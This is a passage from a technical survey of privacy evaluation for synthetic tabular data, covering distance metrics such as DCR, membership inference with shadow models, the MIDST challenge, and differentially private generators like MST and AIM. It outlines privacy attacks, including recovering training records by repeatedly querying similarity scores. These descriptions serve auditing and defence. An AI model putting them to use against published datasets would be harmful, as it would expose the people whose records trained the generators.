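The share clearly catches gross copying, and it also catches partial copying that the average distance misses. Rows from the Adult dataset with half of their values replaced are on average 3.24 columns from the nearest training row, while real holdout rows are 2.27 away. An evaluator who compared averages would call the altered rows safe, but their share of 59.2% shows that they still carry information about the training data. The output of synthpop, an R package, had nearly the same share.

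Shares just above 50% are harder to interpret. If a fraction c of the synthetic rows were near-copies and the rest were ordinary draws from the population, the share would be 50% + c/2. MOSTLY AI's 51.1% on Default could therefore come from 1,100 near-copies among 50,000 rows. It could also come from all the rows tending to be slightly closer to the training data. Chance could explain part of it too, since the real holdout rows scored between 49.8% and 50.5% across the four tables.

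MOSTLY AI still uses this approach. In *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data*, Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues (2025) describe software that writes each row as text, converts the text into 384 numbers with a small language model, and calculates the DCR share from those numbers. They repeat the warning against deleting exact matches.

SDMetrics now also has two DCR measures. According to SDV, one checks for overfitting and the other compares the synthetic table with random data. SDV's *DCRBaselineProtection* page describes random data as providing the best possible privacy. That is true, but because the baseline rewards distance itself, a fresh sample of real people would score worse than random data, even though it reveals nothing about anyone in the training set. Du and Li make a similar objection to raw distances. If the real rows form tight clusters, any good synthetic row will be close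 to a real row, whether or not a particular person's data was used in training.

Researchers often draw strong conclusions from the distances between synthetic rows and training rows. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) presents a generator that can work from only 30 real rows. It reports that these distances do not cluster near zero, and concludes that the generator works without "memorizing or leaking individual training records". The distances are much better evidence against memorizing than against leaking.

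### Tables that pass and still leak

In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) looked at twelve companies that sell synthetic data tools and found that five offered no formal privacy guarantee and relied on distance measures or filters. They then constructed tables that pass the DCR, NNDR and IMS tests while plainly exposing people.

One such table is an exact copy of the holdout. It passes because its distances to the training rows are the same as the holdout's, although publishing it would expose half of the real records. The DCR share would reveal the copying, because it would fall to almost 0%. Another table contains every outlier in the training data, each moved by a tiny amount, along with a very large number of copies of one ordinary point. The moved outliers don't count as exact matches in the IMS test, and they make up too little of the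 table to affect the 5th percentile.

Nobody would release either table, but the second shows a real weakness in the test. Poor fidelity makes the test easier to pass, because many generators produce rows that are further from the training data than real holdout rows are. In Platzer and Reutterer's experiment, CTGAN's rows on Adult were about twice as far away. At that distance, nearly 5% of a synthetic table could be near-copies without lowering the 5th percentile below the holdout's, or about 1,400 rows in a table as large as Adult's training set.

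Ganev and De Cristofaro also showed that the scores can leak information about the training data. Suppose a company lets customers upload a modified synthetic table and see its IMS. An attacker uploads the table once as it is and once with a target's record added. The number of exact matches rises if the target was in the training data and stays the same otherwise, so these two queries always give the attacker the right answer.

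A longer version of the attack recovers records that the attacker does not know. The attacker submits a synthetic row with many copies of a common row whose distance is known, to learn how far the synthetic row is from its nearest training row. The attacker then changes the synthetic row one column at a time, keeping the changes that shorten the distance, until the distance is zero. This recovered 78–100% of the outliers in the training data across five generators and several tables.

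Both attacks need repeated access to the scores, so they don't work against a statistics office that calculates DCR in private and publishes one table. They are a strong argument against offering exact scores as a service, but they don't show whether an ordinary table that passes the tests leaks anything.

### Membership inference with shadow models

Membership inference directly tests whether a generator was trained on a given person's record. The answer may be harmless for a survey such as Adult, but in a table of people with a certain disease, membership reveals that the person has the disease.

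Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, were the first to test synthetic tables systematically in this way. Their attacker knows the target's full record and the type of generator, and has reference rows from the same population. The attack has five steps:

1. Draw many training sets from the reference rows, and make a second version of each that includes the target's record.
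2. Train a generator on every version. These practice generators are the shadow models.
3. Have each shadow model produce synthetic tables, and reduce each table to a list of numbers, such as column averages, category counts or correlations.
4. Train a classifier to tell from these numbers whether the target's record was in the training set.
5. Apply the classifier to the published synthetic table.

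The attacker's advantage is the rate of correct "in" guesses minus the rate of false ones:

advantage = P(guess "in" | target in) − P(guess "in" | target out)

An attacker who guesses "in" for 70% of the synthetic tables made with the target's record and 20% of those made without it has an advantage of 0.5. With the raw data, the advantage is 1 because the attacker can see whether the record is there. Stadler and her colleagues define the privacy gain from publishing a synthetic table instead as 1 minus the attacker's advantage with that table.

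The experiments used Adult and a table of Texas hospital records, with 1,000 training rows at a time. The targets in each table were five people chosen at random and five with rare or extreme values. The random five had privacy gains close to 1. In the hospital table, an attack using only simple column summaries left four of the five unusual patients with gains below 0.8 under all three generators. For one of them, CTGAN gave a gain of less than 0.005, so the synthetic table revealed that patient's presence almost as surely as the real one would have.

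Even the generator that draws each column independently exposed some people. On the Adult dataset, one target's gain fell below 0.32. A record with an extreme value can widen a column's range, and a generator can reproduce that range without reproducing any relationship between columns.

The study used only five random and five hand-picked targets per table, so it shows that some people are badly exposed but not how many. It also didn't check whether its synthetic tables would have passed the distance tests.

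### "The DCR Delusion"

Yao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same tables. They paired each of three generators (independent columns, a Bayesian network and CTGAN) with each of three real tables: Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and a sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales. In each of the nine combinations, they attacked the records of the 100 people ranked most vulnerable by an outlier score.

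The attack counts how many synthetic rows match the target person on random groups of columns, such as age, occupation and marital status. For each target, training the attack took 1,000 shadow models, and testing it took another 1,000 generators. Half of the test generators trained on a set that included the person, and half on the same set with that person's record replaced by someone else's. The AUC is therefore the chance that the attack ranks a table made with the person's record above one made without it.

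The team generated more than 10,000 synthetic tables. In seven of the nine set-ups, every table passed the DCR, NNDR and IMS tests. In the other two, which both used the Bayesian network, 12% of the census tables and 0.4% of the bank tables failed at least one test. Yet in most set-ups the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of the targets, and at least 0.8 for some. Excluding the census tables that failed did not meaningfully change the attack's success on the census.

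To check whether the problem was confined to outliers, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 people in one Adult training set, using synthetic tables from the Bayesian network. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54 of them. With 500 test tables of each kind, chance would typically shift an AUC of 0.5 by only about 0.02, so these are real leaks. All of the synthetic tables passed the distance tests, and they would have passed the DCR test at any percentile from 0 to 10. Selection by outlier score missed at least half of the 200 people, since it picked only 100.

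This is strong evidence that a pass does not mean everyone is protected. Yao and colleagues also claim that average distance is useless for comparing risks, but their evidence for this is weaker. For the Bayesian network on Adult, they plotted each person's AUC against the average DCR of the tables used to attack that person, and found no correlation. But the training sets behind those tables differed by only one person in 1,000, so the average DCR could hardly vary. The plot shows that average DCR can't identify who is at risk, but not that it would fail to separate a generator that copies from one that doesn't.

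They also did not test the DCR share, although it would hardly have been better at finding individuals. In a synthetic table of 1,000 rows, chance alone shifts the share by about 1.6 percentage points, while ten extra rows close to one exposed person would raise it by only half a point.

### The respondent from "Holland-Netherlands"

The most exposed person in the nine set-ups was in the Adult dataset, with CTGAN as the generator. The attack on that person had an AUC of 0.94, and every synthetic table in that set-up had passed the distance tests.

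This person is the only one in Adult whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". When CTGAN trained on the record, the value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables. It never appeared when CTGAN trained without the record, because CTGAN can only produce categories it has seen. An attacker could skip the shadow models and search the table for "Holland". That rule would have an AUC of 0.92 + ½ × 0.08 = 0.96, slightly better than the trained attack.

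DCR misses this because native country is only one of 15 columns. A synthetic row can have the telltale value but differ from the real person's record in age, occupation, education and marital status, which puts it further from that record than many rows with a different country. Yao and colleagues found that the rows with the value were not the closest ones.

However, the example slightly overstates the leak, because this was the only Dutch-born person who could have been in the experiment's training data. The United States had many Dutch-born residents in 1994, so a real attacker who found the value in a synthetic table would learn that the survey had reached one of them, but not which. The leak would be much more serious in a table about one company or small town, where people know who the Dutch-born person is.

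A publisher could prevent this leak by merging rare countries into "other" before training. Yao and colleagues reply that this would remove only one clue, and that others may involve combinations of columns nobody thought to check. They therefore prefer attacks that learn the clues from data.

### Diffusion models and the MIDST challenge

The attacks so far need new shadow models for each target, and training these would be very slow for diffusion models. Most progress on attacking diffusion models came from a competition that the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, ran from December 2024 to February 2025. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

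The organisers trained TabDDPM, TabSyn and ClavaDDPM on samples of 20,000 transactions from Berka, the Czech bank's records. For practice, they gave participants 30 shadow models of each type and told them which transactions had been in the training data. Participants then tested transactions against other models, estimating how likely it was that each transaction had been in the training data, as half of them had. In the black-box tracks they saw only the synthetic tables, and in the white-box tracks they also had the model. The score was the share of training transactions they identified while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of the others, so guessing scores 10%.

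| Access | Single table | Linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data and model | 46% | 35% |
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

The team Tartan Federer won all four tracks. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) explains that attacks designed for image generators did not work on tables. Diffusion models tend to make smaller errors when removing noise from rows they trained on. Those errors depend heavily on which noise the attacker adds, so the team measured them across many noise samples and time steps and trained a neural network to identify training rows from the results.

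Yao and colleagues then used the winning attacks on ten TabDDPM models and ten ClavaDDPM models. All 20 synthetic tables passed the DCR test. For each table, the attack ranked 200 training rows and 200 non-training rows, and they counted the training rows that ranked above all the non-training rows. Guessing would place about one of the 200 training rows, or 0.5%, that high. The black-box attack placed more than 5% of them that high on most of the tables and more than 10% on some. With access to the model, the attack exceeded 20% on all ten TabDDPM tables and on more than half of the ClavaDDPM tables.

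These results show that leakage also occurs with training sets larger than 1,000 rows, but they don't mean that an outsider could compile a list of the bank's training records. Berka has about a million transactions, and only 2% of them are in any one training set. An attacker who catches 25% of the 20,000 training rows and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980,000 makes 5,000 correct flags and 98,000 wrong ones. A flagged transaction then has about a 5% chance of having been in the training data, compared with 2% for a transaction picked at random. A stricter threshold helps, but 200 outside rows are too few to measure its false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, the attacker would wrongly flag 4,900 transactions while correctly flagging 1,000 to 2,000 at the black-box rates above.

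These figures are for single transactions. The risk to a client may be higher, because an attacker could combine the evidence from all of that client's transactions.

Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether TabSyn is safer than TabDDPM. Few participants attacked TabSyn, and those who tried both models did better against TabDDPM. TabSyn may leak less, or it may just be that fewer people have worked out how to attack models that run diffusion on encoded rows. It is also unclear why having the linked tables didn't help attackers. Participants could have ignored the extra information, yet the best white-box score was 11 points lower with it.

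### Objections to the attacks

Defenders of distance measures can point out that shadow-model attackers have unusual resources. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) cites an earlier study that needed 75,000 records in total to evaluate attacks on training sets of 1,000. Few outsiders have that many records from the same population, along with the target's complete row and the generator's code. Du and Li say that existing attacks on synthetic data either assume unrealistic conditions or are too weak to distinguish between generators.

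This is a good objection to reading an AUC of 0.8 as the probability that someone will be exposed. It matters less for an audit, because the publisher has the data and the generator and wants to know what the most capable attacker could do. But small organisations may also lack enough data for an audit. If they set aside most of it for the attack, they would be testing a generator trained on far fewer people than the one they want to release, and each person has more influence on the generator when the training set is smaller.

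DCR is an average, so it cannot show that the most exposed person is protected. This would be a fair defence of DCR if its users claimed only that their generator does not overfit in general. But Platzer and Reutterer present the distances as a way to show that "none of the training subjects is exposed", and some vendors call tables that pass "truly anonymous". Ganev and De Cristofaro answer that privacy depends on the worst case, whereas generalisation is measured on average, so a generator can generalise well overall and still memorize a few people. The 54 people with an AUC of at least 0.8 are a clear example.

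The attacks, however, give only a lower bound on leakage. An attack may fail because the table is safe or because the attack is weak. Ganev and De Cristofaro tried three published attacks on the same outlier in a small version of Adult, with CTGAN as the generator, and got AUCs of 0.56, 0.65 and 0.80. An auditor who used only the first would have found little leakage. An upper bound requires a formal guarantee such as differential privacy.

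An auditor can at least check whether an attack detects a known leak. *CoRTeC* does this by presenting 1,100 real training rows as synthetic and running the same attacks on them. If the attacks missed those copies, their failure on the actual synthetic table would be no evidence of privacy.

### Cheaper estimates of membership risk

Several researchers have looked for a measure between a distance and a full attack. Du and Li proposed the membership disclosure score, which measures how much a person's presence in the training data changes the distance from that person to the nearest synthetic row. They train 80 generators on random halves of the data, so that each person is in about half of the training sets, and compare the distances with and without that person. The table's score is the largest change for any person, which avoids the problem of averaging. The comparison also avoids the problem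 of clusters, because a close synthetic row no longer counts against the generator if it would have been there anyway. But the score still depends on the nearest row, so it would probably miss the Dutch respondent.

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, use distances without any retraining. They measure how far training rows and unseen rows are from the nearest synthetic row, and draw a smooth curve for each group to show how common each distance is. For a person at distance d, with equal numbers in the two groups, the estimated chance of membership is

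P(member | d) = f_member(d) / (f_member(d) + f_non-member(d))

where f is the height of the curve at d. On a 20-core computer, fitting the curves and scoring the test rows took between half a minute and 15 minutes for CTGAN's tables, after a one-off calculation of the distances that took 30 to 90 minutes. A shadow-model attack on CTGAN took 18 to 21 hours for just ten people.

On a large table of Texas hospital records, the method correctly classified 97.5% of people when the generator was a Bayesian network and 50.5% when it was TabDDPM. Guessing would get 50% right. An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal about membership from distances by measuring from each real person and comparing members with non-members. One problem with the usual DCR test is that it discards this information by reducing the distances to one percentile.

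Pathak and colleagues also report severe worst-case leakage that average accuracy hides, but their main example is unconvincing. On the UK census with TVAE, their method was no more accurate than guessing, yet they say it identified at least 10% of members with a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The test set had only about 85,000 non-members, too few to measure such a rate. The table also allows at most 14 different distances, and they found no difference between the distances of members and non-members in their own statistical test. If a tenth of the members stood out that clearly, the test would have detected it. The 10% figure is probably an artefact of how they drew the curve.

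ReMIA, a method by Scassola and colleagues, requires training the generator only twice, on two partly overlapping sets of people, to produce two synthetic tables. A neural network then learns to tell the tables apart. The evaluator gives the network the records of real people who were in only one of the training sets and checks whether it assigns them to the right one. If the generator learned only about the population, the network can do no better than guess. Scassola and colleagues found the method about as sensitive as the best shadow-model attacks.

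ReMIA also reports that modern generators can offer a better balance of privacy and realism than adding noise to real records. Stadler and her colleagues had concluded that synthetic data was no better than traditional anonymisation, but they compared it with a different method, based on an NHS England procedure that deletes rows with rare categories and caps extreme values. That method protects outliers particularly well because it removes or disguises them. ReMIA comes from researchers at Aindo, which sells a generator and was one of the companies that Ganev and De Cristofaro criticised for relying on NNDR.

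ReMIA's score is an AUC over all the people it tests, so it is again an average. If the Dutch respondent were in one of the two training sets, the network could learn that "Holland-Netherlands" belongs to that table and assign the person correctly. But with a thousand people on each side, moving one of them from the middle of the ranking to the top raises the AUC by only 0.0005. An auditor who wants to find such people has to look at individual scores, then run the compute-intensive shadow models on those who stand out.

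## Differentially private generators: the price of a guarantee

Membership attacks can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out. Differential privacy sets an upper limit on how much can leak, and that limit holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the procedure that makes the synthetic table, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the table.

Take any real table D, and a second table D′ that differs from it by one person's row. A randomised generator M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

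P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. If delta (δ) is 0 and ε is 1, no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a person's row as without it. The limit is 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Delta is a small allowance for outputs that break the limit, usually less than one divided by the number of people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes values of ε below 10 as reasonable and below 1 as strong. It also warns that papers use different definitions of "differs by one row". At the same ε, a guarantee that covers replacing a row is about twice as strong as one that covers only adding or removing one.

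The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the output, as long as they don't use the real data again. A private generator can therefore produce any number of rows without weakening the guarantee. Quality scores are calculated from the real data, so the guarantee doesn't cover publishing them unless they have their own privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues note that distances to the closest real row are hard to compute privately.

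### Noise on a count

The simplest private release is a count with random noise added. Laplace noise of size x has a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding one person to the data shifts the density of the released count by at most 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1.

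An error of 1.4 is trivial for a group of 5,000 people (0.03%), but it is almost half the count for a group of 3. More than a third of the time, the published figure for the smaller group will be off by more than 1.

Privacy budgets add up across releases about the same people. A publisher who wants 100 counts within a total ε of 1 can assign 0.01 to each, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 141 per count. The count for the group of 5,000 is then typically off by about 3%, and the group of 3 is too small to detect through the noise.

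Publishers can often add less noise than this. If the 100 counts cover separate groups, such as 100 age bands, each person affects only one count, so every count can use the whole budget and the standard deviation stays at 1.4. If the groups overlap, Gaussian noise helps because its standard deviation only has to grow with the square root of the number of counts. With δ at 0.00001 and ε just under 1, the standard formula gives a standard deviation of about 49 for each of 100 overlapping counts.

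Practical generators count combinations of only a few columns. Counting every possible row would avoid overlapping groups, but a table with 15 columns of ten categories each has 10^15 possible rows, and noise of about 1 in each count would overwhelm the data from the 28,943 people in Adult's training set.

### How MST and AIM generate a table

MST (Maximum Spanning Tree) and AIM (Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism) are the two best-known generators of this kind. An early version of MST won a 2018 competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both methods group numerical values into bins, select combinations of columns, take noisy measurements of them, and generate rows that fit the measurements.

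MST first measures each column separately. It then spends part of the budget estimating which pairs of columns are most strongly associated, and picks a set of pairs that links all the columns without forming a loop. For Adult's 15 columns, that means 14 of the 105 possible pairs. It counts the people in each combination of values, adds Gaussian noise, fits a probability distribution to the noisy counts, and draws rows from it. The distribution contains only the relationships that the measurements imply. If MST has measured age with occupation and occupation with income, but not age with income, it treats age and income as unrelated among people in the same occupation.

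AIM chooses combinations one at a time. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) credits this with helping it adapt to different privacy budgets. In each round, AIM gives every candidate combination r a score:

score = w × (Σ |real count − model's count| − √(2/π) × σ × n)

The sum covers the n cells of the combination's table and measures the current model's error. The second term is the total error that noise of standard deviation σ would typically add. The weight w reflects how much the combination matters to the user. AIM picks a combination at random, strongly favouring high scores, because always picking the top score would reveal something about the data.

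Suppose the model is off by 500 people on a table with 20 cells and by 6,000 on a three-column table with 10,000 cells, and both tables have a weight of 1. With σ = 10, the noise would add errors of about 160 and 80,000. Subtracting these from the model's errors gives scores of about 340 and −74,000, so AIM favours the small table. With σ = 0.5, the scores are about 492 and 2,000, so it favours the large one. A larger privacy budget means less noise, which lets AIM learn finer structure, up to a memory limit that the user sets. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), on a public release of behavioural health data, rates AIM above MST because AIM can concentrate on columns chosen in advance.

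### Good trend scores, missing structure

Ponomareva and colleagues stress that a generator cannot be relied on to preserve anything it has not measured. MST and AIM mainly measure single columns and small combinations of columns, which shape and trend scores also compare. With a large privacy budget, MST would get a trend score close to 100% on the exclusive-or table and still lose the rule. AIM could keep the rule if the user asked for three-column combinations.

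The effect also shows up in real data. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, compared private and non-private generators on several tables, including 1940 census records from Arizona with 25 columns. At ε = 1,000, which leaves very little noise, MST had a trend score of 0.966, against 0.963 for TabDDPM. But a classifier could tell MST's rows from real ones with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for TabDDPM. Predictors trained on MST's rows reached 77% of the F1 score of those trained on real rows, while TabDDPM's reached 102%. MST measures only 24 of the 300 pairs in such a table, and a bigger budget doesn't change that. (Binned numbers may account for some of the difference in detection.)

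Binning can also lower shape scores. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of the capital gains column in the Adult dataset, where values run from 0 to about 100,000 but are 0 for 91% of people. With 100 equal-width bins, the zeros share a bin with everything up to 1,000. If the generator replaces every value in that bin with its midpoint, 500, the synthetic table has no zeros, and the column's shape score is at most 0.09. That one column lowers the average over 15 columns by 6 percentage points. Bins with roughly equal numbers of people avoid this, but finding them requires the private data and therefore uses some of the privacy budget.

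### Private and non-private generators on Adult

Golob and colleagues won NIST's 2025 contest for attacking protected tables. Their attacker knows a person's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status, and uses the synthetic table to guess the other nine columns. The attack score for each column is the share of people whose value the attacker guesses correctly, calculated separately for each value and then averaged, so rare values count as much as common ones. Always guessing the most common value scores about 10.

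These are their results for the Adult dataset with 10,000 training rows. ML efficacy is the F1 score as a percentage of the score from training on real rows, and the attack uses a random forest.

| Generator | Epsilon | Shape | Trend | ML efficacy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | none | 0.99 | 0.98 | 102% | 38.9 |
| synthpop | none | 0.99 | 0.98 | 100% | 28.8 |
| TVAE | none | 0.87 | 0.79 | 98% | 24.1 |
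| CTGAN | none | 0.86 | 0.82 | 96% | 21.2 |
| AIM | 1 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 98% | 20.9 |
| AIM | 10 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 99% | 21.9 |
| PrivSyn | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 92% | 16.4 |
| PrivBayes | 1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 82% | 20.8 |
| MST | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 65% | 16.0 |
| MST | 1 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 76% | 22.1 |
| MST | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 84% | 25.4 |

On this table, AIM's privacy guarantee reduces utility only slightly. At ε = 1, AIM beats CTGAN on trend and ML efficacy, has about the same attack score, and its F1 is only 2% lower than with real data. Its weak point is the shape score, which barely changes between ε = 1 and ε = 10, so noise is not the main cause, and binning probably is.

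The attack score mixes leakage about individuals with ordinary knowledge of the population. One of the nine hidden columns is the person's education level written as a number, which the attacker already knows in another form. At ε = 1,000, the random forest scored 87 on that column using MST's table, and that result accounts for almost 10 of MST's 25.4 points.

To isolate leakage, Golob and colleagues ran the attack on people in the training data and on comparable people outside it. This time the attacker knew every column except income, and the generators had 1,000 training rows. With TabDDPM, the attack scored 86.4 on the training group and 72.9 on the others, a gap of 13.5 points. For the private generators, the gaps ranged from −0.1 to 2.1 points, and none was clearly different from zero.

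But CTGAN and TVAE, which offer no privacy guarantee, had gaps of 0.5 and −0.1. CTGAN also almost always exposed the Dutch-born respondent in Adult. A generator can have an average gap near zero and still seriously leak information about one person, and only the differentially private generators guarantee a limit on such leaks.

Golob and colleagues also varied ε for six private generators. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, average attack scores on Adult rose by 5.7 to 11.4 points. Between ε = 10 and ε = 1,000, they changed by only −0.9 to +3.4 points, because by ε = 10 the generators had captured most of the structure they could represent. But ε = 1,000 can still be less safe than ε = 10. In an earlier study that Golob and colleagues cite, membership inference against MST kept improving up to ε = 1,000. Their own membership tests detected no leakage at ε = 1 or ε = 1,000, but those tests relied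 on row distances, which can miss severe leaks.

### Which private generator?

Other recent comparisons also favour AIM. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) tested private generators on five tables at three privacy budgets. AIM and PrivMRF, which also works from small combinations of columns, were the most accurate overall. On one income table, predictors scored 0.76 to 0.78 with AIM's rows but only 0.38 to 0.41 with PrivSyn's, a far worse result for PrivSyn than the 92% in the table above. The two studies used different data and possibly different software, so a generator's name alone is a poor predictor of its performance.

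Ullah (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Fidelity Metric Variability in Synthetic Tabular Data*, ran each generator repeatedly on three tables. AIM generally matched single columns better than PrivBayes, and its results varied less from run to run. Raising ε from 1 to 5 usually helped, but raising it from 5 to 10 did not help consistently. Increasing the sample from 500 rows to 5,000 usually made results more stable. If a publisher reports the score of only one private table, that score may therefore be unusually high or low because of the noise, especially if the table is small.

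Private neural generators have mostly done worse. They usually limit how much any one person can influence each training step and then add noise to the step. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses AIM and MST in its experiments because recent benchmarks consistently placed methods of their kind ahead of private versions of GANs, the type of network that CTGAN uses. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an exception, DP-TBART, which writes a row one value at a time. It lost to AIM on standard tables but clearly beat it on two datasets with complex relationships among many columns. DP-TBART's developers had built one of those datasets to be hard for methods like AIM. Standard tables may therefore overstate AIM's performance, because small combinations of columns are enough to predict their targets.

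### When the loss is small and when it is large

*CoRTeC* reports another case of small loss. Its method uses the whole privacy budget on a file of noisy counts designed for training a classifier, such as the distribution of each column among people with each outcome. Reviewers can check the file before it leaves the institution, and anyone can then turn it into synthetic rows. On Adult at ε = 2, classifiers trained on those rows came within 0.02 AUC of classifiers trained on an equally large sample of real rows. On a health survey and a bank marketing table, the average difference was at most 0.04. Because the method focuses on one prediction task, it was less accurate than AIM on pairs of columns.

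Small tables lose more accuracy because the amount of noise depends on the privacy budget, not on the number of people. The same noise distorts percentages ten times as much in a table of 1,000 people as in a table of 10,000. On a diabetes table with 1,000 training rows, Golob and colleagues found that MST's trend score was 0.57 at ε = 0.1, 0.79 at ε = 1 and 0.94 at ε = 10, compared with 0.95 for a second real sample.

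The largest loss was on California housing data, in which every column is numerical. At ε = 1 or below, models trained on the output of MST or AIM predicted no better than always guessing the average. At ε = 10 or above, they were about half as useful as models trained on real data. Golob and colleagues conclude that no budget gives both privacy and utility for continuous data, but results from one table and two generators that rely on bins are not enough to establish that. Better bins can improve results substantially, and Ponomareva and colleagues describe a generator, RAP++, that works with the numbers directly.

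A differentially private generator sometimes produces more useful data than a non-private one. On a business survey with 130 columns and 1,000 training rows, MST at ε = 1 had a trend score of 0.85, while the non-private TabDDPM failed to learn the table at all and scored 0.35. How much utility a privacy guarantee sacrifices therefore depends on which non-private generator the publisher would otherwise have used.

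### Checking that the guarantee is real

A mistake in the software can invalidate a differential privacy guarantee. Auditors look for such mistakes by testing the definition directly. They run the generator many times on two tables that differ by one person, and measure how well an attacker can tell which table produced each output. If the attacker does better than ε and δ allow, the claimed guarantee is false.

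Several audits have found false privacy claims. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *"What do you want from theory alone?"*, audited six implementations of private generators. Their method detected known violations in four and a new one in DPWGAN, an entry in an earlier NIST competition. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2025) examined six public versions of that popular generator, including some by its inventors, and found that all six leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed. Ponomareva and colleagues also mention DPGEN, an image generator whose trained model turned out not to be differentially private.

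One fault that is easy to overlook is reading the list of categories from the private table. "Holland-Netherlands" can then appear in the output only when the Dutch-born respondent is in the data, however much noise the program adds to the counts. The list has to come from a public source, or the program has to spend privacy budget to find it. Even *CoRTeC*, which treats these lists as public, took some of them from the data in its experiments. Rounding can also be a problem. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so some noisy values may be possible with one table but not with another that differs by one person.

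Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, found no privacy violation in the version they tested. Their first table held ten identical rows (0, 0, 0), and their second added the row (1, 1, 1) to make the extra person as conspicuous as possible. They trained 5,000 generators on each table with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, and gave the attacker both the synthetic rows and the generator's internal noisy counts.

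Ganev and colleagues express the result as μ. The attacker's task is as hard as seeing one number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and guessing whether the curve is centred on 0 (the person is absent) or on μ (the person is present). The software's privacy calculation gave an upper limit of μ = 0.45, and the attack demonstrated at least 0.43, so the noise was hardly larger than it needed to be. Earlier audits at ε = 1 had found no leakage, which they attribute to a poor way of setting the attack's threshold.

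In this main test, however, the generators measured only single columns, which made MST and AIM identical. The result is evidence that the software adds noise correctly, but the test didn't cover how the full generators choose combinations of columns, a step that also uses the private data.

### What an epsilon means for one person

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the training data. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, seeing the output can raise that probability to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and over 99% at ε = 5. *CoRTeC* explains that the advantage of any membership attack (its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate) cannot exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.762 at ε = 2.

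These limits can make ordinary privacy budgets look meaningless. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (June 2026), from SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, notes that organisations often use ε values of 5 to 10 to keep data useful, and that standard conversions then put the maximum risk as high as 99%. For Gaussian noise in one setting, the project's researchers showed that the risk from any attacker was at most 26%, compared with 99% under the standard method.

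The difference can be this large because ε describes only the most revealing output, which may be extremely rare. The researchers' method uses the whole trade-off between false alarms and missed members. The audit of MST and AIM shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the definition alone would allow an advantage of about 0.47, but a μ of 0.45 allows only 0.18.

For other mechanisms, the standard conversion is exact. In randomised response, people answer a sensitive yes/no question truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and give the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 2.2, nine out of ten answers are true, so reading a person's answer usually reveals the truth. Publishers should therefore state how they added the noise as well as the value of ε. The US Census Bureau used an ε of about 19.6 for its 2020 census, according to Golob and colleagues, but readers can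 infer little about anyone's actual risk from that number alone.

### What theory allows

Blum, Ligett and Roth proved that a private synthetic table can answer a huge number of counting questions fairly accurately if the real table is large. For n people, |X| possible rows and |F| questions, Ponomareva and colleagues give the error on the worst question, as a share of all the people, as at most roughly

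(log |F| × log |X| / (ε × n))^(1/3)

With 30 yes/no columns, a million questions, ε = 1 and a million people, the error is about 7%, ignoring a constant factor. With a billion people, it is 0.7%. The error depends on the number of questions only through its logarithm, so going from a million questions to a trillion raises the error by 26%.

The theorem assumes that the list of possible rows is finite and fixed in advance. It guarantees only that errors are small relative to the whole table. A 7% error in a table of a million people is 70,000 people, so a rare group could disappear without violating the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical method, because the running time can grow exponentially with the number of columns.

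Dinur and Nissim proved a lower limit on the error needed to protect privacy. Suppose each of n people has a secret yes/no value, and an attacker can repeatedly ask how many people in a random subset have a "yes". If the errors in the answers are all well below √n, the attacker can combine enough answers to recover almost everyone's value, even though no single answer reveals anyone's. The result of Blum and colleagues does not conflict with this, because their errors grow as n^(2/3). For 10,000 people, √n is 100, while n^(2/3) is about 464 before the other factors are included.

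This limit rules out a synthetic table that gives almost perfect answers to every question, but it doesn't show that ordinary synthetic tables allow reconstruction. The attacker needs accurate answers about arbitrary groups of known people, and a table that preserves only common combinations of columns doesn't provide them.

Ullman and Vadhan showed that, assuming standard cryptography is possible, no efficient algorithm can take every possible table and produce private synthetic rows that approximately preserve all its two-column frequencies, even though this is a modest goal. In outline, they construct tables whose rows contain digital signatures. To match the frequencies, the synthetic table needs a valid signature, and because the generator cannot forge a new one, it has to copy one from a real person's row.

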